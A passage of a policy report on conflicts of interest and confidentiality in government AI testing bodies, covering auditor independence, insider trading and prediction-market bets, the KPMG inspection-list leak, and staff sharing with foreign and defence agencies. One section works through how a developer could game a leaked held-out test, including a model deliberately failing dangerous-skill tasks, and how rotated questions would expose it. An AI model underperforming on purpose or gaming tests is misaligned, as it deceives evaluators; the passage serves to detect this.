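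Article 31 of the AI Act requires the EU's notified bodies, which check some high-risk AI systems before sale, to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They may not help design high-risk AI systems or offer consultancy that could compromise their independence. These rules would exclude a company in Scale's position from assessing Meta. But they do not apply to tests of general-purpose models, and the provider can usually choose which notified body to hire.

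### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

A private assessor may want the developer to hire it again, even under a stricter contract. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose separating assessors from developers through a new federal clearinghouse. It would set minimum standards for AI auditors, accredit them and oversee their work. Developers who opted in would pay fees to support the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit.

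If developer A couldn't pick its auditor or drop it after a harsh report, the auditor would have much less reason to please A. The fees could also help new auditing firms start up, which would make it easier to find one without ties to A.

The main weakness is that developers could opt out. Those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do so. If a few large companies paid most of the fees, any of them could also threaten to leave. Congress could make participation compulsory for the most capable models. It could start from the subtitle covering independent verification in a House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

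Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the testing partly because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse would also be exposed to political pressure, and an administration that wanted lenient audits could influence which firms the clearinghouse accredited. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes an alternative in which an independent nonprofit would run a shared fund with input from industry and civil society. That would reduce political influence but could increase the influence of the companies paying into the fund.

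Neutral assignment also cannot fix an audit that is designed to check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

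The clearinghouse could choose auditors at random from a shortlist of firms with the right skills and no recent income from the developer or its closest rivals. Choosing at random from all firms would be a mistake, because few can both test an advanced model and keep it secure. CAISI could try the shortlist method with its own contractors without waiting for Congress.

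## Control the use of confidential access and test results

Even a tester with no shares in any developer and no outside clients learns things that other people would pay for. She may know two months before a model's release that it can break into corporate networks, and which prompt defeats its safeguards. An evaluation body therefore has to control how its staff use such knowledge, as well as who may do the testing.

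| What the evaluator learns | Who would gain from it | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased capabilities | Investors and rival developers | Need-to-know access; limits on trading |
| Release dates | Investors, gamblers and rivals planning their own launches | Telling only the people who schedule tests; a ban on bets |
| Security weaknesses | Criminals, foreign spies and rivals' sales teams | Access logs; return or deletion of every copy |
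| A developer's methods | Its rivals, including the evaluator's next employer | Compartments between developers; exit interviews |
| Held-out test questions | Any developer whose model will face the test | Splitting the questions among staff; access logs; fresh questions |

Need-to-know access means that people see only what their task requires. A chemist who scores answers about nerve agents does not need to know the model's launch date, and often does not need to know whose model produced the answers. Access logs record who opened or copied each file, but they deter misuse only if someone reviews them. The body should set automatic alerts for bulk copying and for anyone who opens files on a developer whose models they are not testing.

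Compartments keep each developer's material in separate storage with separate permissions. If a body has only one biology specialist, she may test developer A's model in March and developer B's in May, and compartments cannot stop her from remembering A's material while she tests B's model. The body can at least avoid showing her A's training methods when she needs only the answers A's model gives.

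When someone gives notice, the body should cut their access to sensitive files that day and check what they have recently downloaded. At the exit interview, they should return all material, confirm in writing that they have kept none, and review the confidential information they will still remember. Limits on the new job have to address the risk from what they remember.

### What the law forbids

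The US Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets, processes or operations that they learned about at work, unless the law authorises it. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. The Act covers people on loan from universities and, according to NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information*, staff whom companies assign to agencies under one exchange programme. Prosecutors rarely use it. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, from the federal enforcement tracker TRAC, lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026.

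The Act protects information about companies, so it may not cover held-out questions that government staff wrote themselves. It also arguably does not cover an ordinary employee who discloses information only after leaving. A separate trade secret theft law, 18 U.S.C. 1832, applies to anyone, including former staff and guest researchers, but prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner. Federal ethics rules would cover the questions because they bar employees from using any nonpublic information for private gain, but the usual penalty is workplace discipline.

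Under the STOCK Act of 2012, as reproduced by PocketLaw, every executive branch employee owes the government and the public a duty of trust over "material, nonpublic information" from their job. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. An employee who uses such information to trade shares, or passes it to a friend who does, can commit securities fraud.

Prosecutors had already brought such a case before the Act, according to JD Supra. Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration, used an internal database to see which drugs the agency was about to approve or reject. He made more than $3.6 million in profits and avoided losses, and pleaded guilty in 2011. An AI evaluator with early access to results could profit from them in much the same way.

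The STOCK Act's duty does not automatically bind guest researchers or contractors' staff, but they can still break insider-trading law by misusing information they promised to keep confidential. The American testing center should include that promise and an explicit ban on trading in every guest and contractor agreement.

In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for civil servants and government contractors to disclose certain kinds of information, such as damaging material about defence. A method for defeating a model's safeguards could fall under the Act if publishing it led to a crime, but a launch date almost certainly would not. For ordinary commercial secrets, AISI relies on the Civil Service Code, which requires staff to keep information confidential even after they leave, and on the common-law duty of confidence, under which a developer can sue. Insider dealing is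 a crime under the Criminal Justice Act 1993.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article sets no penalty for an individual who leaks. The Commission can discipline AI Office staff under the Staff Regulations, but it needs contract terms to hold an outside evaluator to account.

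### Shares and bets

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and listed its shares in November. Insider-trading law already covered private shares, but anyone whom an evaluator tips off about an Anthropic model can now trade within minutes. Employees of American public evaluation bodies owe their duty to the government, not to the company whose model they test, so trading Alphabet shares on a secret finding about Anthropic's model could also be illegal.

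A ban on owning developer shares would not stop an evaluator from betting against a cybersecurity company whose product a new model is about to make obsolete. The body should keep a confidential list of companies that each test could affect and require staff to get approval before trading in any of them.

Testers could also profit through prediction markets, where a typical contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract on a model's release by Friday costs 20 cents, a tester who knows the launch is set for Thursday could turn $2,000 into $10,000.

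Some people with inside knowledge appear to be placing such bets already. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reported that four accounts together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025, which it did two days early. Gizmodo described 13 accounts that were opened within 40 hours of the announcement of OpenAI's browser and bet $309,486 on its launch date. OpenAI has fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. None of these reports links the bets to a government tester, but testers with pre-deployment access may know the same dates.

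American law covers many of these bets. The Commodity Exchange Act prohibits federal employees from using nonpublic information from their jobs to trade futures, options or swaps. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those markets, treats many prediction contracts as swaps. Courts have disagreed about whether sports contracts qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026). A contract on a major model launch probably fits the definition of a swap better, because the launch has obvious economic consequences.

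The CFTC first enforced the ban on federal employees in 2026, in a case against a soldier, according to the law firm Katten. In August, the agency settled with Gabriel Perez, a White House teleprompter operator who had bet on the words the president would use. Perez had to give up $107,539 in profits and pay a $65,000 penalty, Renshaw reported for Reuters.

Some departments have added their own rules. A Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic information to bet (ABC News, *New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet*, 2026). The US Department of Agriculture bars employees from betting on any agricultural commodity or any programme it runs. This rule is easier to enforce than the Pentagon's because nobody has to prove what the employee knew. Evaluation bodies should copy it by banning staff and their households from betting on model releases, test scores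 or the fortunes of developers.

### How KPMG got the inspection lists

The closest precedent for a leaked AI test comes from auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of audits by American accounting firms. It keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm, because a firm that knew earlier could fix the selected files and neglect the rest. KPMG admitted the facts of its case in a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB had found faults in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. The firm badly wanted better results, and it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it.

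Sweet left the PCAOB in April 2015 with confidential files on a personal hard drive, including that year's list of KPMG inspections and the criteria for choosing them. On his first day at KPMG, his new colleagues asked him about the inspections over lunch. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner, told him the next day to remember who was paying him. Within days he handed over the list, though by then KPMG had locked nearly all the audit files concerned.

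Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's who still worked at the PCAOB, sent him confidential information while he was pressing KPMG to hire her. After she joined the firm that August, her friend Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB, became the next source. In March 2016, angry at missing a promotion, he read her the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection.

KPMG received this list after issuing its audit reports but within the 45 days that firms had to finish assembling their files. KPMG staff reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested revisions. One partner hid the purpose of the review by telling colleagues that it was routine work covering 35 banks. KPMG's results improved so much that the PCAOB picked out two of the audits as successes worth studying.

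In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 audits that were still under way. One partner whom Sweet warned about a coming inspection suspected that the firm had inside information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. The regulator then inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks to replace the inspections KPMG had known about in 2016. It found faults in six, all in how KPMG had checked the banks' allowances for bad loans. In the original 2016 inspections, it had not criticized KPMG's work on general allowances of that kind.

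KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on training exams. The PCAOB fined Scott Marcello, the firm's former head of audit, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved (PCAOB, 2022). The SEC barred the six people who had faced criminal charges from practising before it, and most of them lost or gave up their accounting licences, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024).

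The criminal cases collapsed, even though four of the six defendants pleaded guilty and a jury convicted the other two, Middendorf and Wada, of wire fraud in 2019. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free while they appealed. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain property, and in December 2022 an appeals court ruled in a different case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that a health agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property.

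In July 2023, prosecutors conceded in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement* that the inspection lists had the same problem, writing that the lists had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power". By March 2024, courts had thrown out the convictions of all six people. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reported that Holder was the last, and that the judge also vacated her conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC, although *Blaszczak* did not affect that charge.

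A government's held-out AI test questions look a lot like an inspection list, while a developer's unreleased model is much easier to call property. Federal fraud law may therefore protect the company's secrets better than the government's, and the American testing center should not count on it to deter test leaks.

Practical controls could have stopped much of the KPMG leak. An alert on bulk copying might have caught Sweet before he left. Wada was assigned to inspect a different firm when he obtained KPMG's list, so stricter access limits might have kept it from him. The PCAOB later tightened its data security and set up an internal ethics tip line. KPMG now locks its files within two business days. An AI evaluation body could similarly require the developer to submit a fixed version of its model before telling it which tests will be run.

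### A leaked AI test

Suppose a held-out test has 200 tasks and developer A's model can pass half of them without having seen them, so it should score about 100, or 50%. Someone leaks 40 of the tasks, and A trains the model until it passes all 40. It would have passed about 20 of those anyway, so its score rises by 20 to 120, or 60%. On a test of a dangerous skill, the model's score would instead fall to 40% if it deliberately failed the leaked tasks.

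If the body then gave the model 200 fresh tasks of the same difficulty, the model's score should return to about 50%. The drop would be suspicious but not conclusive, because a model with a true pass rate of 50% would show a gap of ten points or more between two such tests about one time in 20. The new tasks might also turn out to be harder. To check this, the body could run several other models on both sets. If their scores hold steady while A's falls, difficulty is probably not the reason.

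Rotation can give stronger evidence. The body could divide the 200 tasks into five blocks of 40, give each block to a different member of staff, and replace one block after every round. If one block leaked, A's model would pass about half of the tasks in four blocks and every task in the fifth. A model with a true pass rate of 50% would pass all 40 by luck less than once in a trillion times. A more careful cheat might have the model pass only 32 of the 40, but a score that high would still occur by luck only about once in 11,000 times. The body would also know which member of staff to investigate first.

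This method works less well if the leaked tasks are scattered across the blocks. The body could then rewrite all 200 tasks, changing details such as file names and numbers but testing the same skills. A model that had memorised the 40 leaked answers would lose about 20 passes on those tasks, while on the other 160 it should gain about as many passes as it loses.

None of these checks proves that a staff member leaked anything, because questions could also end up in training data by accident. When a body tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question. The body should run its most sensitive tests on computers it controls, or get the developer to agree not to keep the questions. If it does neither, it should treat every question as exposed after its first use.

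## Share staff and evaluations with foreign governments

Evaluation bodies in different countries have good reasons to share test questions. The same few developers sell their models around the world, and a second team can catch the first one's mistakes. But leaks are harder to trace when two governments hold the same questions. Staff may also move between the bodies and work beside people who have a different employer and different ethics rules, and whose government may have its own AI companies to protect.

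### What the governments agreed to share

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their two institutes intended to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and "explore personnel exchanges". They would also share information about all their work, as far as national laws and contracts allowed. AISI went further when it announced the deal, describing an agreement to "share model access and enable expert talent transfers". The summary does not mention sharing model access, so a developer who read only the summary might not have expected American officials to use a model it had lent to the British institute.

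The institutes soon moved on to testing models before release. They published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December. In October 2025, both developers reported working with the institutes to strengthen their safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

A larger group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, mostly shares methods. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

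The network's first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so no member had to share confidential access. A later exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents in several languages for problems such as fraud and leaks of private data. In 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which covers how to choose tests, keep settings comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

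Canada's institute has also suggested that evaluators be open about a test's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous biological or cyber datasets and details of how to defeat safeguards. Governments could follow a similar rule with each other, sharing methods freely but asking permission before sharing a weakness in a particular model.

### Which links still work

In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a broader technology deal that listed "exchanging talent between the Institutes" among its aims. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the deal was not legally binding and would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. The United States suspended it three months later. American officials were frustrated by Britain's rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation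 after US suspends tech deal* (2025). Trade disputes unrelated to AI could therefore delay staff exchanges between the institutes.

The 2025 deal did not change existing agreements, so its suspension should not have affected the 2024 memorandum. Neither government appears to have published the terms on which anyone has moved between the two bodies.

Foreign governments can also lose access to models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios reported that the ban covered foreign governments, and Fortune (2026) that it also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. In response, Anthropic switched off the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign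 access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI had been testing models before release for years, so either the US government had usually tested them first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

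The security argument is reasonable, because a country will want to repair its government networks before more people can use a model that can break into them. But the request also let one government decide when another could check its companies' products. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. That delay would use up more than half of a 30-day testing period.

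| Link | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK-US memorandum of 2024 | Joint tests, information, possible staff exchanges | Apparently still in force |
| UK-US technology deal of 2025 | Exchange of staff, among much else | Suspended in December 2025; no clear sign that it has resumed |
| AISI's access to unreleased American models | Pre-deployment tests | Restored in October, but still voluntary |
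| International network | Methods and joint exercises | Active |
| UK-Canada partnership | Information on risks; possible staff exchanges and coordinated tests | Renewed on 13 October |
| AISI's offer to other countries | Its testing expertise | Announced on 30 November, without detailed terms |

The American and British bodies both still belong to the international network, and they also share software. AISI gives away a testing program called Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. They could keep using it after a diplomatic quarrel because anyone can keep a copy.

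The newest arrangements extend beyond the United States. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Both announcements came after the September dispute, though neither gave it as the reason.

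### How sharing creates conflicts of interest

If AISI lent a biologist to CAISSI for a year, AISI would still pay her salary and decide her next promotion. Had she been there in September 2026, her American managers might have assigned her to a model that AISI was not allowed to see. British officials would have wanted to know what she found, while her American managers would have expected her to keep it confidential. She might have been unable to satisfy both governments even if she owned no shares in any developer and had no friends at one.

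Her hosts would also have a practical problem. The government addressed the June order to Anthropic and did not publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It is therefore hard to tell how the order would have applied to a foreign tester inside an American agency. A team that relied on a British biologist could have suddenly lost her.

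A secondee's government may also want its own developers to succeed. If French officials helped to compare a model from Mistral, a French company, with one from OpenAI, a poor score for Mistral could embarrass a government that hopes for a national champion. There is no evidence that France's institute has skewed a result, but its staff could fully declare their personal interests without mentioning their government's interest in Mistral.

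Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Britain's AISI can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. This is partly right, but Britain wants investment from American developers and needs their permission to test their models. A British evaluator may have less national pride at stake than an American one when an OpenAI model does badly, but it may also have more reason to worry about losing access to models.

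Another conflict arises when a developer gives one government access to a model and a second government uses that access. A company might trust AISI with a version of its model without safeguards, but not want the same version in a country that could use it for spying. The company's contract with AISI should settle whether AISI may share it. Scale AI's agreement with the US institute is a sensible precedent. Developers could share their results with the international network "if desired", so a developer that said nothing had not agreed to share.

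Consent is harder to manage when one partner is a regulator. The EU belongs to the network, and its AI Office can investigate developers. If AISI told the other members that a developer's safeguards did not stop its model from helping with a pathogen, the AI Office could open an evaluation that ended in a large fine. The developer might then refuse to give AISI access to its next model.

If AISI promised never to tell regulators, A would keep cooperating, but the one body with power to restrict the model might not learn of the danger. A better rule would require A's consent except when there is an imminent threat to life. The Commission can also demand documents directly from A, so it does not have to rely on AISI's goodwill.

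The Commission may have trouble sending information the other way. Article 78 lets it exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator, so the article may not allow the Commission to send them a developer's secrets without that developer's permission.

### CAISSI's duty to represent American interests

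CAISI works with its foreign partners as a fellow tester, but its remit also includes resisting burdensome foreign regulation. In February 2026, NIST said the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, and for approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science".

The two aims often agree, because American developers and their customers would rather have one good test than ten inconsistent ones. The aims conflict when better measurement makes an American model look worse. Suppose the network is drafting advice on how long testers should search for a model's hidden abilities. A longer search finds more dangers, which could give the AI Office more grounds to act against American companies. If CAISSI's delegate argues for a shorter search, she may be right that the extra weeks aren't worth it. But her foreign colleagues cannot tell whether that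 is her real reason, and her instructions give them reason to doubt it.

Other institutes also serve national interests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British testing companies win business, and they see the spread of Inspect as an advantage for those companies. CAISI is unusual mainly in stating its duty to the national interest so openly, which at least lets its partners take it into account.

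The duty also affects how people read tests of foreign models. Suppose CAISI and AISI jointly tested a Chinese model and found that it trailed the leading American ones in cyber skills. The finding might well be correct, but CAISI has a stated aim of American dominance in technical standards. AISI's name would add much more credibility if its staff had run their own tests than if they had only reviewed American figures. The two bodies could help readers judge the result by publishing who ran each part and by testing every model with the same settings and time limits.

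The Commerce Department could remove much of this conflict by assigning the advocacy to its trade officials and leaving CAISI with the measurement. CAISI's staff would still advise on whether a proposed foreign test made technical sense, but they would not have to argue against it. Because the center is so small, they would probably welcome the time this freed up.

### Rules on foreign pay and foreign jobs

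The foreign emoluments clause of the US Constitution forbids anyone who holds an "Office of Profit or Trust" from accepting a payment, gift or post from a foreign state unless Congress consents. In the Foreign Gifts and Decorations Act, Congress consented in advance to small gifts and some travel costs, but not to salaries. If AISI gave a borrowed CAISI engineer £3,000 a month for housing, she would probably need separate authority from Congress to accept it.

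Routing a foreign government's payment through a company does not necessarily make it legal. In 1982 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Foreign Emoluments Clause barred a Nuclear Regulatory Commission employee from consulting for an American firm on a Mexican nuclear plant, because Mexico's government would pay for the work and control the choice of staff. The US government should therefore keep paying anyone it lends abroad.

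18 U.S.C. 207(f) also bars senior officials, for one year after leaving, from representing a foreign government before any US agency or helping it influence an American official's decision. A former director of CAISSI could join AISI the next day and run its tests, but for that year she could not advise British ministers on how to persuade the US government to restore access to a model, even if she never contacted an American official herself. Whether the ban applies depends mainly on basic pay or rank, and most testers fall below the threshold.

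People who held sensitive intelligence posts face stricter rules. Under 50 U.S.C. 3073a, they may not work for a foreign government, or advise one on security, for 30 months after leaving. The ban is permanent for a short list of countries that includes China and Russia. The director of national intelligence can grant waivers. Congress passed the law after three former American intelligence and military personnel admitted to hacking for the United Arab Emirates. The law could cover an NSA official who had reviewed AI models, but not a CAISI tester who had never held an intelligence post.

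A foreign tester who comes to CAISSI would probably be a guest researcher, so section 208 would not cover her. Her own country's rules would still apply, but they may be looser about shareholdings. A British civil servant, for example, remains bound by the Civil Service Code, which sets no fixed limit on shares in a developer. CAISSI would have to write its share ban into her agreement.

Britain's National Security Act 2023 also makes it an offence to disclose a trade secret for a foreign power without authority, and an ally counts as a foreign power. An American secondee at AISI who sent a developer's methods home could therefore be breaking the law unless the sharing agreement permitted it, so a clear agreement protects honest secondees as well as developers.

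The European Commission's terms for seconded national experts deal most directly with divided loyalty. They require the experts to serve only the Commission's interests, and only the Commission can approve the results of their work or sign official documents. The scheme is mainly for member states, so a British or American tester would normally need special approval to join. AISI and CAISI could still copy the rule on approving results, which would let a secondee do useful work without deciding the final score.

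### What happened when governments lent arms inspectors

The UN's weapons inspections in Iraq are the clearest warning about lent staff. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM had few staff of its own, so governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying them. It also needed intelligence from governments, including photographs from American spy planes.

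In March 1999 Barton Gellman of The Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had for three years used agents and listening equipment placed in UNSCOM's operation to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and had often obstructed them for reasons of its own. UNSCOM had already withdrawn in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. But the report seemed to confirm Iraq's complaint and made it much harder for UNSCOM to return, which it never did.

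In December 1999, the Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue rather than by their governments. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbade them to take instructions from any state. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them his inspectors' findings in return.

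AI evaluation bodies can adopt UNMOVIC's ban on outside instructions, but they cannot copy the rest of its structure. The network has no international staff or budget, and its members are national bodies that are supposed to serve their own governments. Iraq also had to admit inspectors under a binding resolution, though it complied badly. But a developer that discovered a borrowed tester collecting secrets for her government could stop supplying models to the host that week.

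The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons generally limits its staff to seven years' service. Regular turnover keeps any one group from controlling the inspectorate and brings in people with recent experience. A seven-year limit would do little at AISI, which is only three years old. It might even do harm, because testers with a fixed departure date have to look for other jobs, and their most likely employers are the developers. Secondments need a shorter limit, perhaps two years, so that the host does not come to depend on staff whose government can recall them.

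Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the state being inspected can refuse. This right is meant to keep out spies, but it can also remove the people best able to find violations. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors, who made up about a third of the agency's most experienced group for that country.

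A developer can already block voluntary testing by withholding its model, which is a stronger veto than rejecting one tester. Giving it a narrow right to object to a named secondee might therefore reduce its power, if in return it promised to accept the rest of the team. The host should decide whether an objection is justified, and should reject any complaint that the tester is too thorough. The nuclear agency can usually send someone else, but an evaluation body may have only one person with the right skills.

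The protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, bars nationals of the inspected state and of the state that requested the inspection from serving on the inspection team. That rule would be too broad for AI. Most leading developers are American, so it would exclude Americans from tests that few other people can run. But it does address national bias, which financial declarations don't reveal.

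### Clauses for a sharing agreement

A sharing agreement should begin with home-state recusal, which means that a secondee does not choose the settings, assign the scores or approve the report for a model from her own country, or for a close rival being compared directly with one. She could still write general tests and run fixed scripts. The agreement should list each country's developers, because a developer's nationality can be unclear. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American owner. Under this rule, a Canadian or Japanese secondee would often be more useful to AISI than an American one, because she could participate fully in testing most of the leading models.

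The onward-sharing clause should cover models, results and test questions separately. Each file needs a label showing whether it may go to the host alone, both bodies, the whole network or a regulator. If a file has no label, it stays with the host. A body should get written consent from a developer before sharing its secrets, and from a partner before sharing its test questions. If there is an imminent threat to life, the body could tell whoever can act and inform the developer within a day. The clause should also cover what happens if permission is suddenly lost. If the US government again tells developers to hold back models, the secondee should stop work and return her copies, and both bodies should preserve the access logs.

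Each secondee should have one declared employer for the purpose of the tests. Her home government can pay her, but only the host should give her instructions about a model, and nobody in her home government should ask for results outside the agreed channel. Her home managers should not judge her by the information she brings back. She should declare any other employer, including an intelligence service, before the host gives her access. If someone in her home government presses her for information, she should be able to report it to an ethics official at either body without harming her career.

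Finally, the two bodies should keep a joint register of interests that lists each secondee's shares, past employers, close family's jobs in AI, source of pay, recusals and posting dates. Where the two countries' rules differ, the stricter one should apply. For example, if CAISSI adopted a full ban on developer shares, a British tester with £5,000 of Microsoft stock would have to sell it before arriving, even if her own department had let her keep it. Ethics officials on both sides need the full register. The public version could give each secondee's home body, role and recusals, but omit the names of junior staff whom foreign spies might approach.

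## Separate testing from defence and intelligence use

Agencies of the same government can also want different things from a test. Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model can break into a type of router that hospitals and banks use. The developer wants to know how the model did it, and the router's manufacturer wants to repair the flaw. An intelligence agency may want to keep the flaw secret from both so that it can spy on a foreign ministry that uses the same router. The Pentagon may also be about to buy the model. These conflicts are institutional, so rules on staff shareholdings and outside jobs would not cover them.

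### How defence work can bias a test

The Pentagon is a customer of the developers that CAISSI tests. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the Pentagon had added models from xAI and OpenAI to a service that already offered Google's. An official who chose one of those models has a reason to hope it tests well, and the developer could lose a contract if it tests poorly. Buyers also have to move quickly, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay".

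A department in a dispute with a developer has the opposite incentive. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make its Claude model available for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported in August that the dispute was still in court. A damaging test result for Claude would have helped the Pentagon's case, whatever the testers' own motives.

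The NSA both defends American military networks and spies on foreign ones. Officials told The New York Times, as Defense One recounted, that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to test military defences and was evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA's director decides which models the June 2026 executive order covers, and also leads US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations. The director therefore judges how dangerous a model's hacking skills are and also commands people who could use them.

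### The American links

CAISSI's main link to the defence agencies is the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The defence members included the NSA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They jointly develop tests and run exercises in which they attack models. This work covers nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers, as well as conventional military capabilities.

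The Pentagon's AI office also leads the military's adoption of AI, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The office's experts know what soldiers need from a model, but it succeeds at its main job when the military uses more AI.

In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) said that one of the taskforce's goals was to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". For the NSA, that could mean protecting a network or breaking into one. NIST also described agreements in which developers waived their terms of service so that CAISI staff could attack their models. In return, CAISI would share results confidentially to help improve safeguards. A developer that agreed to this might not expect an intelligence agency to use the same findings for espionage, and it is unclear from the published descriptions whether the agency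 would be allowed to do so.

The NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISSI on evaluations. Horizon cites reporting that the centre also provides expertise on running commercial models on the most highly classified systems. That work is sensible, but it means that some of the people who judge a model's dangers also help colleagues start using it. In October 2026, the NSA announced joint guidance with CAISSI on handling AI incidents (NSA, 2026), so the two bodies were still cooperating after arguments that summer over which should lead.

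Much of the most sensitive testing needs secure buildings and computers. The Department of Energy's three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have both, as well as specialists in weapons of mass destruction. Under NSPM-11, the NSA and the director of national intelligence must write standard methods for testing AI in national security work. CAISI has no formal role in this, though its staff would probably have useful advice.

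### The British links

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm. His statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), also named the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership set up in 2024 whose members include several universities and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A third partner was the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the public on defending computers.

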